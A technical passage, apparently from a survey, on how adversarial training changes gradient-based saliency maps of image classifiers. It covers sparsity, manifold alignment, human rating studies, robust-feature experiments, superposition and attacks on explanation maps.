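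For a small budget, f is nearly linear around each input, and the penalty depends only on the gradient:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\nabla f\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\|\nabla f\|_1 \qquad\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\nabla f\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\|\nabla f\|_2$$

The norm on the right is the dual of the norm that limits the attack. For an ℓ∞ budget it is the ℓ1 norm, as in the linear model. The gradients (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have the same ℓ2 norm, but their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 1.4. An ℓ∞ attacker can therefore do more damage when the gradient is the second one, so training against that attacker favours the first.

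The theorem describes what happens as the number of training examples, n, and the number of hidden units both grow without limit. The training objective also includes weight decay, a penalty λ on the squared weights. The budget ε and λ both shrink to zero, slowly enough and in a fixed proportion. One valid choice is n hidden units with ε = λ = n^(−1/3). Lunk and colleagues prove that the best networks then approach a classifier that has the lowest possible ordinary loss and, among all classifiers with that loss, minimises

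$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_1 + \alpha\,[f]_B$$

Here α is the limit of λ/ε, and [f]_B measures the complexity of f as the smallest weight-decay penalty among networks of any width that compute f. The theorem guarantees convergence only for some subsequence of the networks.

The proof subtracts the lowest possible loss from the objective and divides the result by ε. As ε shrinks, any remaining excess loss divided by ε grows without limit, so the limiting classifier must have no excess loss. The other two terms determine which of the optimal classifiers the networks approach.

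In a two-dimensional test, Lunk and colleagues assigned the labels in a central square by coin flip, so that every classifier does equally well there. After ordinary training, the decision boundary in the square was jagged. After ℓ∞ adversarial training, parts of the boundary ran parallel to the axes, and the gradient has only one nonzero entry along those parts. After ℓ2 adversarial training, the boundary was roughly diagonal.

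This test also shows where the theorem is weak. The ℓ1 penalty can only choose between classifiers that are tied for the lowest loss. With the absolute loss above, ties are possible only where both labels are equally likely. With cross-entropy, which most image classifiers use, there are no ties, because the loss is strictly convex in the output and the theorem assumes that data can occur everywhere in the input region. The penalty therefore does not change the limiting classifier. At a typical budget such as 8/255, the penalty is large enough to outweigh some ordinary loss, which is probably how it makes real gradients sparser, but the theorem does not cover that case. It also assumes that training finds the best network or comes very close, and it does not cover deep networks.

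Lunk and colleagues' experiments support the ℓ1 explanation more directly. They measured sparsity with the Hoyer index, which for a gradient g with d entries is

$$H(g) = \frac{\sqrt d - \|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d - 1}$$

The index is 0 when all entries of the gradient have the same size and 1 when only one is nonzero, and rescaling the gradient does not change it. The experiment used networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 units, trained to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. The index was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 after adversarial training, and 0.22 after training directly on the objective from the theorem.

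These values are still low. Independent random numbers from a bell curve would give an index of about 0.21 for a picture with 3,072 values, so the defended network's gradient is no more concentrated than such noise.

They also trained deep ResNet-18 networks on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, five times at each budget. The Hoyer index rose with the ℓ∞ budget. Even small budgets, which hardly lowered clean accuracy, gave gradients with a smaller ℓ1 norm and more entries close to zero. ImageNet networks showed the same trend, although very few entries were exactly zero. The most informative comparison is with ℓ2 adversarial training. As the dual-norm argument predicts, it made the networks more robust and lowered the ℓ1 norm of their gradients but hardly changed the Hoyer index, which even fell slightly at larger budgets.

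### Changes off the data manifold

Sparsity does not explain why a gradient should follow the object in the picture. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, base their explanation on the idea that realistic pictures form a thin curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. A small change can either move a picture along this surface to another realistic picture or move it off the surface.

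A network's gradient provably lies along the data surface exactly when the network is insensitive to small random changes off that surface. A tiny change u in the input changes the output by about ∇f·u. If u is random noise of equal strength in every direction, the average squared change in the output is proportional to ‖∇f‖². The part due to off-surface noise is proportional, by the same factor, to the squared length of the gradient's off-surface part. For example, if the gradient is (3, 1) and only the first direction lies along the surface, off-surface noise accounts for 1/(9 + 1), or 10%, of the average squared change.

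Most robust training penalises sensitivity in all directions equally, so it is not obvious why it would mainly reduce off-surface sensitivity. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a classifier needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell classes apart, while off-surface sensitivity doesn't help, so training can remove it without raising the ordinary loss. They acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved this step.

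To test the idea, they trained CIFAR-10 networks with gradient penalties, random noise and a smoothness penalty, at many strengths and with ten random starts each. They also tested ℓ2 adversarial training. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures. For the alignment score, they compared each network's gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model would change the picture to make it more typical.

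With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive off the surface than along it, and their gradients were poorly aligned. As the training became stronger, off-surface sensitivity fell, sensitivity along the surface stayed about the same, and alignment rose to a peak. Beyond that point, the networks also lost sensitivity along the surface, and both accuracy and alignment fell, so a stronger defence does not always give clearer maps.

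Another test used MNIST digits with an added letter "A" that did not depend on the label. An undefended network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training made this difference much larger.

The two theories make conflicting assumptions about where data lie. Lunk and colleagues assume that data can occur anywhere in the input region, while Srinivas and colleagues assume that data lie on a thin surface. The theories also explain different properties of gradients, sparsity in the first case and alignment in the second. Srinivas and colleagues found aligned gradients after training with gradient penalties and with noise, neither of which involves an ℓ∞ attack, and Lunk and colleagues found that ℓ2 adversarial training did not make gradients sparser. An evaluator should therefore measure alignment and sparsity separately.

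### Stability and feature-map smoothing

Bhusal and colleagues also compared maps before and after adding a little random noise to a picture, without altering the prediction. The defended networks' maps were more alike, but these networks did worse on relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the logits. A lower value is better, and for gradient maps on CIFAR-10 it rose from 2.33 to 2.55.

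Bhusal and colleagues see this as a drawback of adversarial training, because a map can change noticeably while the logits hardly change. But some of the rise may come from the measure itself, which divides the change in the map by the change in the logits. Adversarial training is meant to make outputs change less, so it tends to shrink the denominator. For example, noise might change an undefended network's map by 10% and its logits by 1 unit, and a defended network's map by 6% and its logits by 0.5. The ratio would rise from 10 to 12, although the defended network's map is steadier.

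The proposed remedy blurs the network's internal feature maps during both training and use. After the first block of layers, a Gaussian filter smooths each feature map, a small learned layer mixes the results, and the network adds them to the original signals. This kept nearly all of the gain in sparsity and made maps more alike under noise. Relative output stability, where lower is better, improved clearly on Fashion-MNIST, from 13.12 to 11.77, but barely on CIFAR-10, from 2.55 to 2.54. Accuracy changed little except on ImageNette, where clean accuracy fell from 70.8% to 66.6%.

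### Do people find the maps more useful?

In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) asked six radiologists to rate gradient maps from an undefended network and two adversarially trained ones. The maps were for chest X-rays, knee MRI scans and CT scans of lung tumours.

One of the defended networks used dual batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal signals using their average and spread. Attacked pictures produce different signals from clean ones, so Han and colleagues gave the network a separate set of normalisation settings for each kind of picture and shared all the other weights. They found no significant difference in diagnostic performance between this network and the undefended one on clean pictures.

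Each radiologist independently rated 100 pictures from each dataset. The scale ran from 0, for no relation between the map and the disease, to 5, for a map that pointed to it clearly. These are the average ratings:

| Pictures | Undefended | Adversarially trained | With dual normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance, but even the best maps were mediocre. On this scale, a score of 2 means a "doubtful" moderate relation to the disease, and 3 means a definite but partial one. Han and colleagues say it is still not known whether the maps improve diagnosis.

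Dual normalisation also complicates a before-and-after comparison. A user does not know whether someone has attacked a picture, and so cannot know which settings to choose. Han and colleagues report that adversarial training does not flatten the loss surface in the same way when the network uses the clean settings. An evaluator therefore needs to run the attack and make the maps with the settings that the network will use in practice.

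Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps for 20 pictures from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without telling them which network had produced each map. The students rated, from 1 to 5, whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

| | Undefended | Adversarially trained | With smoothing |
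|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Most of the gain in trust came from adversarial training, and smoothing added very little. Some students described the adversarially trained networks' maps as sharp but incomplete. Higher trust is useful only if people mainly trust the correct predictions, and the study did not test whether the maps helped students spot errors. Both studies measured how well the maps match what people expect to see, not whether they show what the network used to make its predictions.

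### Tables and other defences

The evidence for tabular data is weaker. The bachelor's thesis *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?* (Senthilkumar, 2024) compared networks using counterfactuals, which are inputs altered until the model's prediction changes. It measured how far each counterfactual was from real examples of the new class, so a smaller distance means a more realistic counterfactual. Some searches stopped as soon as the prediction changed, and others continued until the input was typical of the new class according to the model.

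| Data | Training | Stopped at the boundary | Continued beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Undefended | 0.437 | 0.390 |
| MNIST | Strongest adversarial training | 0.412 | 0.221 |
| California Housing | Undefended | 1.673 | 2.358 |
| California Housing | Strongest adversarial training | 1.196 | 2.762 |

On MNIST, adversarial training made both kinds of counterfactual more realistic. On California Housing, a table with eight features per example, it made counterfactuals at the boundary more realistic but those from longer searches less realistic. This was true at all three strengths of adversarial training. Senthilkumar suggests that the training moved the model's representation of a typical example away from the real data. The columns of a table also lack the spatial structure of a picture, and a small change to one column can change what an example means. The study used only one small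 network per dataset, so how general the difference is remains unknown.

Defences other than adversarial training can also change maps, but the size of the effect varies. Gradient penalties improved alignment in both Etmann's and Srinivas's experiments. Training with random noise also improved it in Srinivas's, but Han and colleagues found that noise was a poor substitute for attacks. One radiologist rated 100 X-ray maps from networks trained with weak noise, strong noise and adversarial examples, giving average scores of 1.14, 1.35 and 2.14 respectively.

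These studies all changed how the network was trained. Purification doesn't change the classifier, so for the same input, a map of the classifier alone is the same before and after the defence. To see any effect, the evaluator has to explain the whole system, including the purifier. Gradient maps may then fail for the same reason as gradient attacks. For example, a gradient map of the Hyperprior compression defence would show very little, because the defence's gradients were about as useful to an attacker as random numbers.

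Some researchers use a defended classifier's gradients to help explain an undefended one. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) did this in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* to show how a patient's retina would look with or without a disease. Their adversarially trained classifiers had more informative gradients than ordinary ones but were considerably less accurate, so the researchers adjusted the defended classifier's gradient until it lay within a set angle of the ordinary classifier's, and used the result to guide a diffusion model. Experts could not tell the generated colour photographs of the retina from real ones, but could often identify generated cross-sectional scans. The images' realism comes partly from the defended classifier and the diffusion model, so it is weak evidence about which features the ordinary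 classifier relies on.

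## Do explanations show why performance under attack changed?

After adversarial training, a classifier's maps often become sparser and follow the object more closely, and its adversarial accuracy rises. It is tempting to conclude that accuracy rose because the classifier stopped relying on fragile features. But at least three different changes could produce the same pair of maps:

- **Different features:** the defended model relies on different patterns in the picture.
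- **Smoother gradients:** the defended model relies on the same patterns, but its gradient varies less between nearby pictures.
- **Masked gradients:** the gradient no longer shows how the output responds to larger changes, so both the map and the measured accuracy mislead.

The rippled function from the discussion of gradient masking, 10x + 0.1 sin(1000x), shows how much a map can change while the features stay the same. If this function is a model's score, its slope varies between −90 and 110. Removing the ripples makes the slope a constant 10 but changes the score by at most 0.1.

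The two maps alone cannot separate these readings, but further tests can:

| Test | Different features | Smoother gradients | Masked gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the suspect pattern from the pictures | Only the undefended model loses much accuracy | Both models lose similar amounts | Both models lose similar amounts |
| Run transferred, gradient-free and adaptive attacks | Most of the gain remains | Most of the gain remains | Much of the gain disappears |
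| Average the undefended model's gradient over noisy copies | Its map still differs from the defended model's | Its map comes to resemble the defended model's | Little information |

More than one reading can be true of the same model, so an evaluator may need to estimate how much each contributes.

### Training sets with only some of the features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, provide the strongest evidence that undefended and defended models use different features. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed change:

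$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0 \qquad\quad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

In the linear worked example, the strong feature scores 0.9 without an attack and 0.7 under attack. Each weak feature, after rescaling, scores 1 without an attack and −1 under attack. The weak features therefore predict the label better than the strong feature only when there is no attack.

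Nobody can list the features of a photograph in this way, so Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network to select them. They built a "robust" version of the CIFAR-10 training set as follows:

1. Train a network adversarially, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training picture x, pick another training picture at random as a starting point.
3. Adjust the starting picture's pixels over 1,000 steps, until the network's last hidden layer responds to it much as it responds to x.
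4. Give the result the label of x.

Because the starting picture is random, the only features that predict the new label are the ones step 3 copied from x, which are those the adversarially trained network uses. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these pictures without any attacks and tested it on the original test pictures. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an undefended network in step 1.

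| Training | Clean | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, "robust" pictures | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, control pictures | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data reproduced about 56% of adversarial training's gain at the smaller budget and 31% at the larger one. The control pictures gave almost no robustness, so the gain did not come from the pixel adjustment itself. Masked gradients are also an unlikely cause, because accuracy levelled off at about 48% when Ilyas and colleagues ran up to 2,500 steps of PGD and an attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss. AutoAttack, which came out a year later, might have lowered the figures somewhat.

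The experiment does not fully rule out smoother gradients as the cause. The pictures come from an adversarially trained network, so they could pass on some of that network's other properties along with its features. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new network had a different architecture, but this shows only that the pictures do not encode one network's particular weights.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

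In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile features alone are enough to classify pictures. They attacked each training picture so that an undefended network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled it as that class. Nearly every picture in the new training set looks mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

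| Choice of wrong class | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| None (original training set) | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Always the next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, every dog in CIFAR-10 is labelled "frog". A network that learned what dogs look like would also call the dogs in the test frogs, and would score close to zero. The 43.7% must therefore come from patterns that the attack added and that also occur in ordinary pictures of the new class.

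The same idea may explain why adversarial examples transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a set of this kind. The architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

There are two main objections. Gabriel Goh showed that an attack towards a random class also adds a little robust evidence for that class, which accounts for a small part of the 63.3%. This cannot explain the 43.7%, because the robust features in that experiment point to the wrong answer. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful, so some attacks work without using predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that fragile features are one cause of vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats the remaining cases as a separate category, "adversarial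 bugs".

If an undefended model relies on patterns that people cannot recognise, an accurate saliency map of it should look like noise. Ilyas and colleagues warn that techniques for making maps more readable, including SmoothGrad, can hide features that the model uses.

They also analyse a case in which different features are the only possible reading. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so its gradient cannot become smoother or masked. Suppose the classes have averages of +μ and −μ on each feature, and each feature varies independently with variance v. The best ordinary classifier gives each feature a weight of μ/v. Training against an ℓ2 attacker with a small budget replaces v with

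$$v_r = \frac{v}{2} + c + \sqrt{cv+\frac{v^2}{4}}$$

where c depends on the budget and is 0 when there is no attack. Take an outline feature with μ = 1 and v = 1, and a texture feature with μ = 0.2 and v = 0.01. The ordinary weights are 1 and 20. With c = 0.1, they become 0.84 and 1.46. The gradient now points much more nearly from one class average to the other, which is the kind of change that makes a map look cleaner.

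### Different features can be worse features

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training can make a classifier rely more on backgrounds. They compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones on several image datasets, including some that separate objects from their backgrounds.

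A classifier can gain adversarial accuracy by relying more on the background. Suppose the label y is ±1, an object feature always equals y, and a background feature equals y on 90% of inputs and −y on the rest. A linear classifier that uses only the object has perfect clean accuracy, and every input is at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from the boundary. If the classifier also gives the background half the object's weight, clean accuracy is still perfect, but the distance rises to 1.34 for the 90% of inputs with typical backgrounds and falls to 0.45 for the others. At ε = 1.2, adversarial accuracy is 0% for the first classifier and 90% for the second.

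The benefit depends on the norm. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, the same background weight leaves the typical distance at 1. If the background feature were twice as large, a weight of 0.4 would raise the distance to 1.29. Moayeri and colleagues likewise report in their theory that ℓ2 training increases reliance on misleading cues, but ℓ∞ training does so only when those cues are larger than the genuine ones.

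Srinivas's adversarially trained network largely ignored an added letter "A", but that letter, unlike many backgrounds, had no connection with the label. A cleaner map therefore doesn't show that the defended model has stopped using the background.

### Accounts based on superposition

Some researchers have recently looked for the cause inside the network. A hidden layer with n neurons can represent more than n features if each feature is a direction in the space of the neurons' signals. These directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This arrangement, called superposition, causes little trouble when few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each by 0.1 raises the target by 0.5.

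*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. The average overlap between features was about twice as large in an ordinary network as in an adversarially trained one.

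The evidence from real classifiers is less direct, because nobody can yet measure or control superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis took ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet at several attack budgets and trained a sparse autoencoder for each. This is a second network that rebuilds a layer's signals from a small number of active features. The more robust the classifier, the smaller the reconstruction error, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. They say they know of no other explanation, but robust networks' signals might vary in fewer ways, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap.

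Clean pictures activated an average of 126 features in the last group of layers, compared with 128 for FGSM pictures and 351 for PGD pictures. This fits the theory that strong attacks activate many features at once, but it does not show that the extra features caused the errors.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. In a similar toy network, 30 features had a large amplitude, to represent robust features, and 70 had a small amplitude. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 small-amplitude features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of them.

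The experiment's design makes this result unsurprising. The large features had 30 times the amplitude of the small ones, so with a squared-error loss they mattered 900 times as much. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input's length, and the large features account for most of that length. At one of the sparsity levels, the budget was about five times the size of an active small feature. An attacker could therefore overwhelm any small feature, and the network lost little by dropping it. Elimadi also chose the four sparsity levels from the range where adversarial training consistently dropped more features.

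Superposition complicates comparing maps, because a defended model could keep the same features and store them with less overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes from toy models and vision transformers that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but does not show that it is necessary.

### Does the map depend on the model?

A saliency map cannot explain a change in a model if the map hardly depends on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals backwards through the network, gave similar maps even with the upper layers randomised, and these maps mostly traced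 edges in the picture. An evaluator can run this check on both the original and the defended model before comparing their maps. Passing the check shows that a map depends on the weights, but doesn't show that it identifies the right features.

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested whether input gradients are largest at the pixels that distinguish the classes. They made two versions of each dataset, one keeping only the pixels with the largest gradients and the other only those with the smallest, and trained new networks on each. If large gradients mark the distinguishing pixels, the first version should give higher accuracy. It did when the gradients came from adversarially trained networks, but often did not when they came from ordinary networks.

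They also built images with a handwritten digit in one half, chosen at random, and an uninformative pattern in the other. Ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both halves, while adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted the digit. Only the digit could help either network predict the label, so the difference between the gradient maps is poor evidence that the ordinary network relied on the pattern. In a before-and-after comparison, the "before" map may simply be less accurate than the "after" map.

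Attribution methods also disagree with each other about the same model. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They add that most methods measure associations relative to a reference and do not show what would happen if someone changed a feature.

### Attacks on the maps

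An attacker can change a map without changing the prediction. *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2019) demonstrates this with small changes to pictures. With the rippled score, for example, raising x from 0 to 0.00314 changes the slope from 110 to −90 but raises the score by only 0.03.

*On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) describes how Dombrowski and colleagues altered a picture so that its explanation map displayed the words "This explanation is manipulated". The paper itself studies attacks on Grad-CAM, using small CIFAR-10 networks and a budget of 8/255. Some attacks were meant to turn the map into a square while keeping the prediction, and others to change both the map and the prediction.

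Attacks on maps can fail for technical reasons, just as attacks on predictions can. When the attack maximised cross-entropy to change both the prediction and the map, the prediction term dominated the loss, and only 22.6% of maps came close to the square. Targeting the most likely wrong class instead raised this to 99.3% and lowered accuracy to 0%. Maps also needed at least 200 steps to converge, while accuracy levelled off much sooner.

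Hahnemann and colleagues then compared ordinary adversarial training with map-aware versions, which also penalise changes in the map. They tuned the attacks separately for each defended model and ran them for 500 steps. On models trained with any of three ordinary methods (PGD training, TRADES or MART), an attack that kept the prediction turned essentially none of the maps into a square. The same attack succeeded on 99.9% of pictures against one of the map-aware versions, even though that version had been trained against exactly this attack. The map-aware versions also took about six times as long to train. Ordinary adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from more than 91% to between 74.6% and 79.8%.

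Hahnemann and colleagues recognise that an explanation map can be hard to manipulate without being accurate. A model that gave every picture the same map would look perfectly stable. They therefore also measured how much each defence changed the maps of clean pictures. For the three ordinary methods, the mean squared difference was 0.036 to 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they consider small. This corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.2 at each point. They treat a small difference as desirable, but if a defence makes the model use different features, an accurate map should change.

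Someone who controls training can manipulate maps more thoroughly. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) trained networks to highlight the border of every picture in their Grad-CAM maps. These networks recognised fake irises with 97.66% accuracy, against 97.23% for networks trained to follow regions people marked as important.

This is possible because Grad-CAM explains a single logit. Adding the same quantity to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it can change the gradient of each logit. Piland and colleagues therefore explain the difference between one logit and the average of the others, where any shared quantity cancels out. They fine-tuned ImageNet networks to produce border maps and measured how far each kind of map moved. These are the mean squared differences:

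| Network | Grad-CAM | Difference from the average logit |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.102 | 0.046 |
| ResNet | 0.232 | 0.057 |
| Inception | 0.255 | 0.040 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.111 | 0.115 |

The new map was more stable on three of the four networks. All the maps for each network came from a single fine-tuned version, so the test does not include an attacker who targets the difference map itself.

### Defences built from explanations

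If maps identify the features that make a model vulnerable, retraining the model to avoid those features should make it more robust. Two defences from the same research group are based on this idea.

In *Explainability-Driven Defense* (2025), Wang, Uddin and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps from a stronger network, a ResNet-50, to decide which parts of the training pictures to keep. They blacked out or blurred the other regions and retrained a small network on the edited pictures. A third version dimmed the regions that mattered to the small network but not to the ResNet-50.

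In *Explainability-Guided Defense*, Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026) used LIME on a ResNet-18 to flag features that had large gradients, had unstable scores or lacked support from a reference network. They then masked these features, penalised the model's gradients on them and added FGSM examples to the training data.

Both papers use ℓ∞ budgets on the 0-to-1 scale, so 0.01 is about 2.6/255. The table shows some of their results:

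| Defence | Data | Attack and budget | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, blurring | CIFAR-10 | PGD, 0.01 | 8.97% | 10.06% |
| Grad-CAM, blurring | CIFAR-10 | PGD, 0.10 | 0.00% | 9.89% |
| Grad-CAM, blurring | CIFAR-100 | PGD, 0.05 | 0.00% | 1.09% |
| Grad-CAM, dimming | CIFAR-10 | FGSM, 0.01 | 28.26% | 30.37% |
| Grad-CAM, dimming | CIFAR-10 | PGD, 0.01 | 8.91% | 8.26% |
| LIME | CIFAR-10 | FGSM, 0.03 | 21.95% | 50.05% |
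| LIME | CIFAR-10 | PGD, 0.01 | 44.06% | 71.41% |
| LIME | CIFAR-100 | PGD, 0.01 | 23.06% | 41.96% |

The Grad-CAM defence shows no convincing gain. With blurring, accuracy under PGD stays close to 10% on CIFAR-10 at every budget from 0.01 to 0.10, and close to 1% on CIFAR-100. Random guessing would give the same scores, because the datasets have ten and 100 classes. A network that ignored the image would also have the same accuracy at every budget. Dimming adds about two points under FGSM and nothing under PGD.

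The LIME defence has much larger gains, but its training includes FGSM examples, which can raise accuracy under attack without any explanations. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with FGSM training alone, so we cannot tell from the figures how much LIME contributed.

Some of their other results suggest gradient masking. On foggy images at a budget of 0.03, the defended model has 57.48% accuracy under FGSM but only 2.01% under PGD. Networks trained on FGSM examples are known to fail in this way. Across all corrupted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy under FGSM at the same budget is 82.45%, compared with 50.05% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, which should be easier to classify.

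Wang and colleagues also derive a minimum size for a successful attack, but this minimum is not guaranteed, because it relies on a linear approximation and leaves out the flagged features on the grounds that their gradients are small. An ℓ∞ attacker can change all of these features at once, so 1,000 features with gradients of 0.01 have the same combined effect as one feature with a gradient of 10.

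Neither paper reports an adaptive attack or even AutoAttack. A useful control would be to retrain with masks of the same size in random places. If the random masks worked as well, the explanations would not be the reason for any gain.

### Testing an explanation with an intervention

An explanation of a change in accuracy should predict what will happen when someone intervenes on the model, the pictures or the attack. An evaluator can apply this standard in four steps:

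1. Turn the map into a claim about both models, such as "the undefended model relies on the background and the defended model does not".
2. Choose an intervention and write down the expected result before running it.
3. Apply the same intervention to both models, with a control of equal size.
4. Measure clean accuracy, then attack each model separately and measure adversarial accuracy.

In the linear worked example, the contributions suggest that the attack works through the weak features. The evaluator can test this by restricting which features the attacker may change:

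| Attacker may change | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| All five features | 0% | 95% |
| Only the weak features | 0% | 95% |
| Only the strong feature | 95% | 95% |

The attack on the undefended model needs only the weak features, and without them it hardly works. This confirms the explanation.

For photographs, replacing a region can harm a model simply because the result looks unnatural, so the control matters. Suppose an evaluator replaces the background and, separately, random regions of the same total size. In this invented example, clean accuracy changes as follows:

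| | Original | Background replaced | Random regions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| Defended | 87% | 84% | 83% |

The undefended model loses 20 points more when the background is replaced than it does under the control, while the defended model loses one point less. This supports the claim that the defended model relies less on the background, but it does not yet show that this is why adversarial accuracy rose. To test that, the evaluator could train an undefended network on pictures with shuffled backgrounds and measure how much of the defence's gain it reproduces. Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, so they could quantify the features' contribution.

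The intervention also needs to be independent of the map. A gradient attack limited to the pixels that a gradient map highlights will tend to succeed because both use the same gradient. Replacing whole objects or backgrounds, or retraining on altered pictures, avoids this circularity.
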